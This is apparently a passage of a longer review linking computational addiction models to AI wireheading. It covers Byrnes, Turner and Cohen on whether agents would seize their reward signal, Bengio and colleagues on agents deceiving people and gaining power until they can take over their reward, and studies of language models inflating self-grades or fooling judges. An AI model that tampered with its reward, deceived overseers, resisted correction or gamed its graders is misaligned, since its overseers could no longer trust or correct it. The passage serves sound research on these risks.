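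The failure matters less than it seems, because the bound of 1,200 ignores discounting. Eating a healthy seed every five moves has a discounted value of about 32. With that figure in place of 1,200, the threshold for k falls to about 2.4. An agent with γ = 0.9 should therefore take a drug worth six seeds, however much harm it does later.

Behzadan and colleagues repeated the training 20 times for each version of the game, for up to 22,000 iterations, and then ran 100 test games. The agents in the game without drug effects earned significantly more reward, even though the other agents' totals included reward from drugs. Both groups of drug-taking agents levelled off at a mediocre score while the agents without drug effects were still improving. The large-surge group did better than the small-surge group, which the researchers attributed to the bigger reward per drug.

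That is decent evidence for an addictive policy, because an agent in either drug version could have avoided the drugs and played roughly as the healthy agents did. Like Metoyer's puzzle agents, it failed to learn a better available plan.

The evidence for compulsion is much weaker. In the test games, the agents ate only slightly more drugs than healthy seeds, and the difference was not significant. An agent that ate whatever was nearest would produce much the same numbers. An agent that craved a fruit worth six seeds should have taken detours to reach it. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that the agents may have settled on a mediocre compromise and that more exploration could fix this.

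The design also mixes two effects of the drug, which gives more reward and makes the snake much longer. A longer snake dies more easily and has more situations to learn about. In the comparison version, the drug did neither. A fourth version, in which the drug lengthened the snake by eight cells but gave no reward, would have separated the score lost to temptation from the score lost to length.

The experiment also leaves out D, the central feature of Redish's model. The Snake drug is an ordinary reward of 30 or 120, so the value table can learn to predict it exactly, and the error then shrinks to zero. The agents are closer to the short-sighted button presser than to Redish's cocaine user. The name "addiction" comes from the psychopathological approach, but ordinary discounting and incomplete learning explain the result.

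Storing the Snake-playing agent's values in a table makes the experiment easier to interpret, because no neural network adds errors of its own and a researcher can look up the exact entry behind any choice. The experiment shows that an agent can end up with a poor, drug-taking policy without touching its reward mechanism or rewriting its code. It can't show how often this would happen in larger systems, or whether an agent with a planner would foresee the problem and avoid it.

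### When habits and judgement disagree

Experiments with animals suggest that a brain can assign more than one value to the same drug. Redish describes a test in which the number of lever presses needed for each dose keeps doubling, from one to two, then four, then eight. Rats in this test will press more times for cocaine than for the sweetener saccharin. But when Serge Ahmed's laboratory offered the same rats a lever for each, they reliably chose saccharin. Redish thinks that repeated pressing probably relies on a habit system and choosing between two levers on a planning system, and that the two systems value cocaine differently.

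Researchers can tell habits from plans by spoiling the reward. If a rat has learned to press a lever for cheese and then gets sick from cheese, a planning rat stops pressing because it predicts that pressing will bring cheese, whereas a rat acting from habit keeps pressing because it has stored only that pressing is good. Animals behave as if they are planning after a little training, and as if from habit after a lot. Several drugs, including cocaine and alcohol, push animals towards habit.

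Keramati and Gutkin (2013), in *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, try to explain why people keep taking a drug they judge to be bad for them. Their model divides behaviour into levels of abstraction. The top level might represent "make tea", the level below "boil water" and "put tea in the pot", and the bottom level the individual movements. The model stores a separate value for the same course of action at each level.

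The top level learns fastest because it treats the whole plan as a single step. Lower levels must learn the values of many small steps, so the model lets each lower level learn from the one above it. Keramati and Gutkin link this transfer to a chain of dopamine connections that runs from the ventral striatum, which they associate with abstract plans, to the dorsolateral striatum, which they associate with motor habits.

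When a lower level completes the last step of a plan, its prediction error is in effect

error = value at the level above − value at this level + D.

Because D is zero for food, learning stops when the two levels agree. For a drug, learning stops only when the lower level's value exceeds the upper level's by D. The next level down learns from this inflated value and adds another D, so the small distortions at each link accumulate down the hierarchy.

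In *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict*, Keramati and Gutkin (2012) simulated a reward of 10 with D = 2 and later added a punishment of −16. The table applies these values to a five-level hierarchy, assuming that the top level values the drug correctly.

| Level | Food | Drug | Food, then punishment | Drug, then punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
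| Top, abstract plan | 10 | 10 | −6 | −6 |
| Second | 10 | 12 | −6 | −4 |
| Third | 10 | 14 | −6 | −2 |
| Fourth | 10 | 16 | −6 | 0 |
| Bottom, movements | 10 | 18 | −6 | 2 |

Once punishment follows the drug, the top level assigns it a negative value, while the bottom level still assigns it a positive one. Food produces no such conflict. If the drug also inflated the top level's estimate by 2, every drug figure would be 2 higher and the pattern would be the same.

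The disagreement affects behaviour only when the bottom level controls the choice. In this model, the level with the most certain value estimates has control. Early on that is the top level, because it learns quickly. After long training the lower levels' estimates become more certain, because their detailed representation of the task eventually allows more precision. An animal punished early will therefore stop taking the drug before a strong habit forms, whereas one that has taken it for a long time may continue. This matches the experiments Keramati and Gutkin cite, in which animals ignored punishment only after prolonged drug use.

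The model also fits measurements of dopamine in rats over three weeks of cocaine use. A cue for cocaine soon triggered dopamine release in the ventral striatum, but only after extensive training in the dorsolateral striatum. When experimenters damaged the ventral striatum on one side of the brain, the dorsolateral response did not develop on that side. These results existed before the model, so reproducing them is a weaker test than predicting them.

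Keramati and Gutkin predict that if researchers start punishing rats after long cocaine training, the dopamine response to the cue will soon drop below its baseline in the ventral striatum but stay above it in the dorsolateral striatum. This prediction depends on the disputed assumption that the brain treats punishment as negative reward.

Because Keramati and Gutkin drop Redish's floor on the error, the value at each level eventually settles and the error falls to zero. Blocking then occurs with drugs as well as food, as Panlilio and colleagues found. The strong responders to nicotine are harder to explain. After moderate training, the model's lower levels are still learning and could learn a second cue, but the same should happen with food. The model can explain the difference only if its lower levels take longer to settle for nicotine than for food.

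### Adding impatience to the hierarchy

Keramati and Gutkin's model does not discount future rewards, though people with drug problems tend to discount them steeply. Palod, Baths and colleagues (2025) added discounting in *Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. This was awkward because steps differ in size between levels. One top-level step might contain two steps at the middle level and four at the bottom. When they applied the same discount factor at every level, the value of food shrank from the plan at the top of the hierarchy to the hand movements at the bottom.

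Their solution gives each level a discount factor that suits the length of its steps. If the top level has a factor of 0.9 per step, the middle level uses √0.9, about 0.949, and the bottom level uses the fourth root, about 0.974. Four bottom-level steps then multiply a reward by 0.9, the same as one top-level step. Before a lower level learns from the one above, the model removes the upper level's discount and applies the lower level's own. In a test with two food rewards of 10, the earlier reward had a value of 9 and the later one 8.1 at every level.

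They then had agents choose between a food reward of 15 and a drug reward of 15 followed by a punishment of −10, with D = 3 and three levels. They forced a single level to make all the choices, and ran each setting with ten random seeds and 1,500 episodes per run. Drug seeking increased as control moved down the hierarchy. It also increased at every level, including the top, when they lowered the discount factor from 1 to 0.8 and then to 0.6.

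A simplified calculation shows why the two effects reinforce each other. Suppose both rewards arrive after one top-level step and the punishment arrives one step later. Food is then worth 15γ at every level. The drug is worth 15γ − 10γ² at the top level and 6 more at the bottom, because D is added twice between them.

| Discount factor | Food, all levels | Drug, top level | Drug, bottom level |
|---|---|---|---|
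| 1 | 15 | 5 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 5.6 | 11.6 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 5.4 | 11.4 |

Impatience shrinks both the value of food and the punishment for taking the drug, but D stays the same size because it enters the error directly. At a discount factor of 1, even the bottom level values food more than the drug. At 0.6, the bottom level prefers the drug, and the top level comes closer to preferring it.

How often the simulated agents sought the drug partly reflects chance, since they chose at random with a bias towards higher values. At the setting Palod and colleagues used, an agent choosing once between two options picks the one valued 4 points higher only about 60% of the time. They also tested a version in which food took one step longer to reach than the drug, and the lower levels then preferred the drug at every discount factor.

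Palod and colleagues have not yet compared their agents' discounting with data from people who use drugs, and they concede that removing and reapplying discounts may not be biologically realistic. Doing so requires each level to know how many steps away the reward is. This is less of an obstacle for a designed agent, since a programmer can store the number.

### What a remedy at the top can reach

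In all of these models, the drug gives a real reward, and the fault develops in the values the agent learns from it, not in the reward module. In Redish's 2004 model, the value function is distorted, and a planner that relied on it would inherit the distortion. In the Snake experiment, the distortion is in the table of action values, the agent's only layer. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, it is mainly in the low-level habits, while the top level can still identify the drug as harmful. Palod and colleagues find the same pattern, except that steep discounting also biases the top level towards the drug.

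In the hierarchical models, giving the top level better information would therefore do little to cure the agent, because that level already identifies the right action but no longer determines which one the agent takes.

A larger penalty could work in the hierarchical model, but it would have to outweigh all the distortion at the lower levels. In the five-level example, the drug's value becomes negative at the top level once the punishment exceeds 10, but at the bottom level only once it exceeds 18. With ten levels, the bottom level's threshold would be 28. In Redish's model, no penalty that arrives with the drug would be large enough, because the error has a floor. In Snake, a smaller reward for the drug would remove the temptation.

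The top level could also take back control and overrule the habit. That would stop the behaviour but leave the habit's high value in place, which is how Keramati and Gutkin explain relapse. Therapy or abstinence may restore control to the abstract levels without removing the old habit. Stress or another dose can then weaken that control, and the habit returns. Similarly, if a supervisor only blocked a bad action in an artificial agent, the action would return whenever someone switched the supervisor off, unless the agent had also relearned the underlying values.

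Cutting the link between levels would deal with the cause more directly. When Keramati and Gutkin did this in simulation, the distortion no longer accumulated. But the link is there to speed up learning, so the agent would learn more slowly without it. In a designed agent, it would be better to find whatever corresponds to D and remove it from the learning rule.

The top level can also act before the habit takes over. Redish discusses precommitment, in which people restrict their own later choices, and exercises in vividly imagining future rewards so as to discount them less. A planner that could predict its own habits might lock away the button while it still had control.

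All of these remedies assume that the top level is sound, but it may not be. Redish points out that someone who robs a shop to pay for drugs is planning, not acting from a well-practised habit. A teenager who starts smoking because he wrongly believes it will make him attractive is also planning. In such cases, giving the planner more control would only help the agent get the drug.

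## Whether a planner would want its own reward signal

A planner that understood its own design could predict that tampering with its reward would yield more reward than doing any task as intended. Researchers disagree about whether it would then tamper. Steven Byrnes argues that a planner pursues whatever it has learned to value, which may be candy or friendship rather than reward. Others expect a capable enough agent to end up pursuing the reward signal anyway.

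### How a concept acquires value

In Byrnes's design, the Steering Subsystem issues reward, and the Learning Subsystem models the world and plans. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* pictures the planner as an agent with desires and the learning rule as a little demon that edits them. The agent starts with no desires. The demon understands nothing about the world and adjusts the desires by rules of thumb whenever a reward is unexpected.

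When a child first eats candy, the child's world model already contains a concept of eating candy, but the concept has no value yet. The Steering Subsystem detects sugar and issues a reward that the value function did not predict. In a step Byrnes calls credit assignment, the learning rule then raises the value of whatever the child was thinking about at that moment, which is mostly the candy. The next time the child thinks of fetching candy, the value function returns a high number before any sugar arrives, and that plan beats the alternatives. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes calls the value function's output a "valence guess", and the function learns from the "actual valence" that follows.

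Credit also spreads to the steps that lead to a reward. When Byrnes first owned a smartphone, he took it out only to check Twitter. After a while, reaching into his pocket became attractive in itself, and he did it without knowing why.

The planner can't run the reward module on an imagined event. It learns about reward only by receiving some, so a plan's score depends on the values that past rewards have attached to the concepts in it. Byrnes, for example, says he has never taken cocaine and is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, yet imagining it leaves him mostly neutral. His world model contains the right forecast, but he got it from reading, which barely changes the value function. A first dose would change it a great deal, which on this account is why people become addicted to cocaine by using it and not by learning how it works.

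One man's indifference to cocaine is weak evidence. He has other reasons to avoid it, such as his health and the law, and some people who have never tried a drug badly want to try it. But the example shows that an agent can predict a large reward without wanting it, if the prediction and the wanting come from different parts of the agent.

### Why the order of experience matters

An agent of this kind can still come to value its reward signal if it has a concept of the signal and that concept gets some credit. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, wanting more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, wanting only reward. He thinks almost all humans have the weak drive but not the strong one, if the desire to feel good counts as a wireheading drive.

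Timing makes the agent less likely to value its reward signal, because credit may go mainly to whatever came just before the surprise. The order in which the agent learns things also matters. Suppose each candy gives a reward of 10, the agent predicts reward by adding up the values of the concepts active at the time, and the learning rule adds a tenth of the prediction error to each of those values. The agent eats some candy before it has a concept of its reward signal. Once it has that concept, both it and the candy concept are active whenever the agent eats. The table shows where the two values settle.

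| Candies eaten before learning of the signal | Value of candy | Value of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 9.97 | 0.03 |

Once candy predicts the reward, almost no prediction error remains to give the second concept value. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers" and relates it to blocking, which Panlilio and colleagues found in rats given cocaine. The protection would fail for a drug like the one in Redish's model, because such a drug keeps the error from ever reaching zero.

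Even with an ordinary reward, a value of 0.03 may not stop a planner from wanting its own reward signal, because a planner that knows how its reward works can imagine a signal far stronger than candy ever produced. If value rises in proportion to the strength of the signal, a signal about 390 times as strong as usual would be valued above a candy. A value function may not extrapolate this way, but Byrnes's account doesn't rule it out. He suggests finding the concept of the reward signal inside the world model and fixing its value at neutral, though he doesn't know how to do this. One of his readers proposed withholding the reward number from the world model, which would work only until the agent learned to inspect its own running program.

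In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner makes a broader case that doesn't depend on a brain-like design. In his view, reward during training strengthens whatever computations led to it. An agent rewarded for putting away trash may learn routines for recognising, finding and putting away trash. It need not represent reward at all, let alone prefer reward to a clean room. Turner concludes that deep reinforcement-learning agents will not come to value reward "intrinsically and primarily".

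That conclusion is too strong. Turner's mechanism shows that training need not produce a reward-seeker. But the computations that lead to reward could include one that represents reward and pursues it, and training would strengthen that one too. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of algorithms, whereas Turner thinks the necessary conditions are narrow. The post asks for proofs or experiments that would show which algorithms have reward as their target, which is a better question than whether reward is the target in general.

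### The button and the wire behind it

Byrnes has long thought it a bad idea to control a robot with a remote-control reward button, but he originally doubted that the robot would necessarily want to grab the remote. But in a 2025 online exchange, he imagined a big red reward button on a wall, with a wire behind it, and expected that an agent that could see the button would want it pressed and would seize control of it if possible.

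He still didn't think the agent would necessarily break open the wall and short the wire, even if it kept a drawer of similar buttons and wired them up all the time. By its present values, shorting the wire would destroy the best thing in the world and leave the agent no longer caring about that thing. If the agent did short the wire, its values would change and it would want to do so again.

A critic in the exchange called this balance "awfully delicate". A very dull agent would enjoy watching videos of the button being pressed, and a smarter one would care about the real button. A slightly smarter agent still would notice the wire, and then the circuit it leads to. The critic doubted that designers could make an agent care about exactly the right link in this chain.

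Byrnes replied that experience would correct the mistake about videos, because an agent that watched one would get no reward and lose interest. He is right about the videos, but the same process supports the critic's argument about the wire. An agent that keeps trying things learns to value shortcuts by the reward they yield, so it will give up on videos and, if it ever touches the wire, switch to the wire.

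The critic also argued that some people refuse cocaine because evolution, rather than learning within a lifetime, has made humans care about the real world. On this view, an artificial agent that learned only from its own reward would not care about the real world. Byrnes agrees that evolution supplied drives such as the fear of heights, but he thinks they work through reward, so a designer could in principle build similar ones. Another participant in these debates noted that drug users tend to become less capable as their addiction deepens, which limits the harm they can do. An agent that grows more capable with every reward would not have this limit.

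Byrnes concedes that the agent would wirehead if its value function ever matched the reward function perfectly. But if the two never came to resemble each other, reward couldn't shape the agent's goals. The designer therefore needs learning to go far enough to shape those goals and stop before the match is perfect. Byrnes doesn't claim to know a reward function that would make a superintelligent agent of this kind safe.

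An agent that refuses to stimulate its own reward signal may still be unsafe. If it refuses because its present values would change, it has the same reason to refuse correction by its designers. Byrnes expects the planner to sabotage the demon by default, unless the planner has come to value the demon's edits.

### An agent that investigates what its reward means

Byrnes's argument does not apply to an agent that deliberately works out what produces its reward and then aims for that. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analyse an idealised agent of this sort in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*.

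In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. This removes the usual worry that the designers are measuring the wrong thing. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the real world, so it must learn how its actions affect the number.

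Everything the agent has seen is consistent with reward following either the number on the box or the number in front of the camera. The agent can test this by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The computer receives whatever the camera sees, so the reward becomes 1, and the agent correctly learns that it can have full reward without improving anything. More generally, Cohen and colleagues argue that if people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied with the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

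The test can be worth running even if the agent thinks the camera explanation is unlikely. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step and 1,000 steps remain. The test takes one step, and at worst the agent loses that step's reward. If p is the probability of the camera explanation, the expected gain is 0.4 × 1,000 × p and the expected loss is 0.6 × (1 − p), so the test is worthwhile once p exceeds about 0.15%. With only ten steps left, the threshold would be 13%. The earlier inequality for the delusion box gives a threshold of 71% for the same honest reward, because it compares using the box forever with never touching it and leaves out the option of a one-step trial.

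Once the agent found the card, it would want to keep it in place. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the conclusion that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food. Any remaining risk to the reward gives the agent a reason to use more energy to protect it.

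*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, adds that the prospect of tampering could affect an agent's behaviour long before it is able to tamper. The agent would have reason to preserve itself, gain power and deceive people until it could take over its reward safely, so good behaviour in the meantime would be poor evidence about its aims. Bengio and colleagues reason that because training maximises expected reward, the best policy includes tampering. Turner would object that training may never produce the best policy, and that the policy it does produce need not aim at reward.

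Cohen and colleagues state that their conclusion depends on a few assumptions. The test with the card implies some of them: the agent must think of the camera explanation, must not begin with an overwhelming bias against it, and must have little to lose by running the test. A capable planner could easily meet these conditions. But the agent must also choose its actions by predicted reward, which Byrnes's planner doesn't do. That planner could know all about the camera and still prefer a better world, if "a better world" was the concept credited with the reward. A comment below Byrnes's essay on desires makes a similar distinction. Much of the analysis of wireheading assumes that the agent maximises future reward, which may be false of trained agents generally but true of a planner built to do it.

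Cohen and colleagues also discuss possible remedies and raise concerns about each. The remedies include training agents to imitate people and making them myopic, so that they care only about the near future. An agent that cares only about its next reward has no reason to spend a hundred steps securing its supply, but it is also the most easily drawn to pressing a nearby reward button.

### Which values judge the offer

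Tomasik (2014) argues that wireheading may be uncommon even among agents that understand it. Simple agents don't know how to do it, though they may do something similar by accident, like a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a bulb forever. More sophisticated agents would see that wireheading defeats their current goals. Tomasik thinks the outcome depends on whether the agent evaluates an action with the values and beliefs it has beforehand or with those it would have afterwards.

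Tomasik illustrates this with a version of the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would make people believe that they, their families and the world were perfectly happy. He models a parent's utility as their own happiness plus half the happiness of each of two children. Suppose the parent's happiness is 5 and each child's is 8, for a total of 13. In the machine, the parent's happiness would rise to 10, but the neglected children would fall to 2 each. The parent refuses because the total, judged by their present beliefs, would drop to 12. Once inside the machine, the parent would believe that everyone was at 10, for a total of 20, so an agent that judged the choice by those later beliefs would accept.

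The result in this example depends on the children. Without them, the parent's utility rises from 5 to 10 under either evaluation. An agent whose only goal is its own future reward is like a parent without children, since it is smart enough to use the machine and loses nothing by using it. Tomasik isn't sure of his conclusion either, and mentions that he has heard of AI systems that did wirehead.

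The argument also assumes that the values the agent uses to judge plans will continue to determine its decisions. In *Superintelligence and wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong describes how one part of an agent might take control of another, even if the agent's utility depends on the state of the world and not on a reward signal. He divides the agent into five modules, which interpret evidence, suggest plans, predict their results, rate the results and make the final decision. Improving one module could make it pursue its own narrow task in ways that damage the whole agent. For example, a decision module that became good at predicting ratings might choose actions that inflate future ratings, or might rewire the rating module.

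Suppose the rating module gives an honest plan 7 out of 10 and gives a plan to rewire the rating module 2. A decision module that chooses the plan with the highest current rating will pick the honest plan. One that treats ratings as reward and maximizes their total over 100 choices will pick rewiring, because honest plans total 700, while rewiring earns 2 once and then 10 for each of the other 99 choices, for a total of 992.

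A commenter asked Armstrong why anyone would train the decision module on its future ratings when its job is to make a good decision now, and noted that the rating module would still have to approve a plan to modify the agent. These objections hold for most sensible designs, but not if the designers make the natural mistake of training the decision module by reinforcement learning on the sum of its ratings. Byrnes reports a related problem in his own design, where the part that generates thoughts searches for ones with high scores, and some may score highly only because they distort the scoring.

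### Pleasures the agent has never tried

Byrnes's planner ignores the wire as long as it has never felt the result. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this would last. They imagine an implant that produces constant ecstasy, switches itself off long enough for the user to eat, and has none of the usual drawbacks of drugs. Someone who judged the implant by their current goals would refuse it, because it would make them stop caring about those goals, but someone who judged it by the sum of future rewards would accept.

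Humans are a mixed case because they value very abstract ideas, including the idea of doing rewarding new things. A person who has enjoyed many new pleasures can therefore be drawn to one they have never tried. Similarly, if the agent in the candy example had discovered candy, then cake, then music, it might come to value the concept of "a new source of reward", which includes the wire.

This is a serious problem for the cocaine argument. Byrnes's theory can explain it, because "a new source of reward" is a learned concept like any other. But lack of direct experience then no longer guarantees the planner's restraint, which depends instead on how its values generalise.

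Herd and colleagues call deliberate changes to an agent's goals motivation hacking. In representation hacking, the agent keeps its goals but changes its picture of the world so that they seem fulfilled. An agent that values fluffy bunnies might simulate them instead of looking after real ones, much as the goal-seeking agent used the delusion box to see a finished wall. Motivation drift is an unplanned change in what the agent wants, as when someone learns to like mushrooms. Representation drift is an unplanned change in how the agent interprets the same goal, as when someone decides that cows count as pets and deserve the same protection.

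Preventing one of these changes tends to encourage another. Fixed goals written in advance would stop motivation drift, but a learning agent's concepts would keep changing, so the goals could come to mean something else. An agent told to make people happy might begin in conventional ways and later decide that forcing heroin on them fits the goal better. Letting value spread by association, as it does in humans, makes goals more robust to such shifts. A Christian who loses their faith may go on helping the poor because helping has become valuable in itself. But it also allows motivation drift, and can lead an agent that values real bunnies to value simulated ones.

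An agent could also guard against motivation hacking by predicting the full consequences of each option and judging them by its current goals. Herd and colleagues accept the logic but worry that a mind that did this for every thought might be too slow to compete. They suggest a compromise in which the agent uses quick learned values to select thoughts and full prediction to select actions. Even then, the goals would have to be defined so that no simulation could satisfy them. Herd and colleagues reasoned about designs without building or testing any, so we don't know how severe the trade-offs are.

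### What divides the two sides, and how to test it

Much of the dispute comes from imagining different planners. Cohen's agent scores plans by predicted reward, and Byrnes's scores them by learned value. A real agent may do both, as the layered agent with the button does. Its reward predictor may give the wire a low score if it has learned only from rewards the agent has received, but will give it a high score if it can use everything the world model contains about circuits. Greater intelligence moves the agent towards the wire only if the extra knowledge affects how it scores plans.

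de Font Reaulx, in slides from 2026, proposes treating reward signals as information about value and not as the thing that has value. An agent built this way could conclude that a short-circuited signal carries no information and ignore it. But Cohen's agent also treats reward as information, and its trouble begins when it asks what the information is about.

Even a planner that relies entirely on learned value may not be safe for long, because it may touch the wire by accident. If it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of touching the wire each day, it has a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 days and less than 1% for 5,000. The number of touches it takes for the agent to prefer the wire depends on how fast values update. Suppose the button has a learned value of 10 and the learning rate is 0.1. If the wire gives a reward of 1,000, one touch raises its value from 0 to 100, and the agent prefers it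 from then on. If the wire gives 50, its value overtakes the button's on the third touch.

An experiment could distinguish between these views. Researchers would train an agent in a simulated room where pressing a button gives reward and a wall hides the wire. They would then train its world model on information about the wire, such as recordings of another agent shorting an identical one, with that agent's reward readings visible. The wire itself would deliver no reward during this training. Before going further, they would check that the world model predicted a high reading from shorting the agent's own wire. Otherwise, the agent might leave the wire alone only because its world model didn't predict the high reading.

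The researchers would then open the wall, switch off random exploration and record the agent's first choice. Later choices would be harder to interpret, because both sides expect the agent to return to the wire once the wire has given it a large enough reward. A second wire, connected to nothing, would show whether the agent was seeking reward or just curious.

On Byrnes's account, an agent relying on learned values will usually choose the button first, particularly if it learned about the button long before the wire, and understanding the wire better won't change this. His 2025 critic would expect more capable agents to move to the wire without ever having experienced it. If Herd and colleagues are right, agents that have already discovered many new sources of reward should try the wire sooner than agents trained only with the button. Including a planner that scores plans by predicted reward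 would help check that the experiment works, because such a planner should go for the wire as soon as the wall opens. Researchers would need to repeat the test with agents of increasing ability, because a small agent ignoring the wire would be consistent with both Byrnes's view and his critic's.

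## Language models that grade themselves or run without a task

Developers train some current language models on grades the models give themselves, which lets the models influence their own reward. A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, something scores it, and the learning rule adjusts the model's internal weights to make high-scoring text more likely. After training, the weights usually stay fixed and the model receives no more reward. Reward can therefore drive a loop during training, but a loop in a finished model needs another explanation.

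### Grades that set the reward

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* describes the most direct test. Africa and Ting trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to label film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news stories in one sentence. The true score for the summaries was ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds. The three conditions differed in whether the model graded its own answers and whether that grade set the reward.

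| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | Source of the reward | Average grade minus true score, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | True score | n/a |
| Honest | Yes | True score | about 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | about 0.92 |

In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while the true score was about 0.05. In Control, both were about 0.20. The Honest condition uses the same prompts as Selfgrade, so it shows how much a model overrates its work when the grade doesn't affect its reward. This overrating accounts for 0.55 of the inflation on summaries. The other 0.37 or so comes from letting the grade set the reward.

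Africa and Ting also prove that always awarding the top grade is the best policy at any discount factor, because it gives the maximum reward every time, as the delusion box does.

The models need not have worked any of this out. In the Selfgrade condition, an above-average grade makes both the grade and the answer before it more likely, whatever the answer contains. Once nearly every grade is 1, almost none is above average, so learning nearly stops and the model keeps giving the kind of answers it was already giving. Because nothing rewarded good summaries, the bad ones are weak evidence that the model gave up the task for reward. The result also doesn't settle the dispute over whether a planner would want its own reward signal.

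The closest thing to a pleasure-seeking deadlock in these experiments is a training run that has reached maximum reward and stopped improving. But the loop is in the training process, and the finished model only adds one inflated grade to each answer. Inflation doesn't always ruin the answers, since Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while its grades were inflated.

### Wrong answers that convince the judge

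A model can also raise its grade indirectly, by writing answers that it will accept when it judges them. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3 models write several answers to school maths problems and judge them without seeing the correct solutions. Training then made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Zhou separately checked the answers against the correct solutions but did not use the results in training. The models also had to answer without showing their working, which kept their accuracy low and left many wrong answers to exploit.

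After two rounds of training, the main model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but still got only about 20% right. Part of the rise could have come from the judge becoming more lenient, so Zhou also gave the wrong answers to a frozen copy of the original judge. On a smaller sample, that copy accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, acceptance did not inflate and accuracy rose by 3 percentage points.

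Other judges also accepted the new errors more often, though the increase varied. A Gemma model's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 76% to 92%, and a Llama model's rose from 48% to 57%. Even a panel that required three models from different families to agree accepted 55%.

The gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. At 20% accuracy, a judge that accepts everything overstates success by 80 points, and Zhou measured a gap of about 74. When a model could reason step by step, it was right 84% of the time before training. The gap could therefore be at most 16 points, and the measured gap was about 9.

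The same limit may be enough to explain why Africa and Ting found inflation of only about 0.20 on film reviews. They suggest that models are more likely to inflate their grades on ambiguous tasks such as summarising, but a model that labels 80% of reviews correctly can't overrate itself by more than 0.20 on average, even if it gives itself full marks every time.

As a remedy, Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer before using the candidate's, and accept the candidate's only if the two matched. In these experiments, this cut the acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1.2%, and when Zhou used it as the training reward, the rate stayed at zero. With this method, the judge accepts a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake itself, so it needs to be good at the problems. Here it could solve about 93% of those the candidate had got wrong. If it could solve only 30%, Zhou's guarantee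 would allow it to accept up to 70% of the wrong answers, although the real figure would be lower unless the two kept making identical mistakes.

These models behaved more like the racing boat than like an agent that controls its own reward signal. They exploited a poor measure of correctness, whereas the Selfgrade models set their own grades directly.

### Agreement, confidence and self-praise

Some training methods reward a model for agreeing with itself, without a separate judge. The model might answer the same question many times and receive a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the majority. Suppose it gives the right answer 45% of the time and the same wrong answer 55% of the time. Training makes the wrong answer more likely until the model always gives it. Average reward rises from 0.55 to 1 while accuracy falls from 45% to zero. If the percentages were reversed, the same training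 would raise accuracy on that question to 100%.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied rewards based on majority votes or on the model's own confidence. They conclude that all such rewards sharpen preferences the model already has. With every method they tried, accuracy rose and later fell, though the timing varied. Training on small datasets avoided the decline. They also have preliminary evidence that self-verification can keep improving a model on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one. Self-grading may therefore work, provided the check depends on something other than how good the answer looks to the model.

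*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar late collapse, in which a model learned to get its evaluator to approve wrong solutions. Including correct answers for 1% of the training prompts prevented it. A developer who watched only the reward could miss the collapse, because the reward keeps rising throughout.

The tricks can be crude. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict how software would respond to an agent's actions. The model began adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully", which raised its score from the judge without making the predictions more accurate. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that models trained on their own verification signal inserted stray non-English tokens into stories.

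### Why studying a scorer is different

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry into a hacking incident that July, found that the AI agents involved seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how an evaluation's scorer worked. This differs from self-stimulation, in which an agent triggers its own reward and the reward leads it to do so again. In an evaluation, the score usually goes to the people running the test and doesn't change the model's weights.

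An agent might study a scorer to learn what counts as success or to find a way to cheat. Cheating can be a serious safety failure, and learning how a scorer works could be a first step towards tampering with it. But an agent that cheats to pass a test and then moves on is not in a self-stimulating loop.

### Ten cycles with nothing to do

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave language models no task or reward and fed each output back as the next input. Szeider ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each, with ten cycles per run. The agents could save notes between cycles and send messages to a human operator, who wrote only in reply.

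In 7 of the 18 runs, the agents gave themselves projects. One agent running OpenAI's o3 read about ant colonies, designed a search algorithm inspired by them and wrote code for it. It had no way to run the code, but found four bugs by reasoning through it. In 4 runs, the agents experimented on themselves. An agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, got it wrong and redesigned the experiment. In the other 7 runs, the agents wrote philosophy about their own nature.

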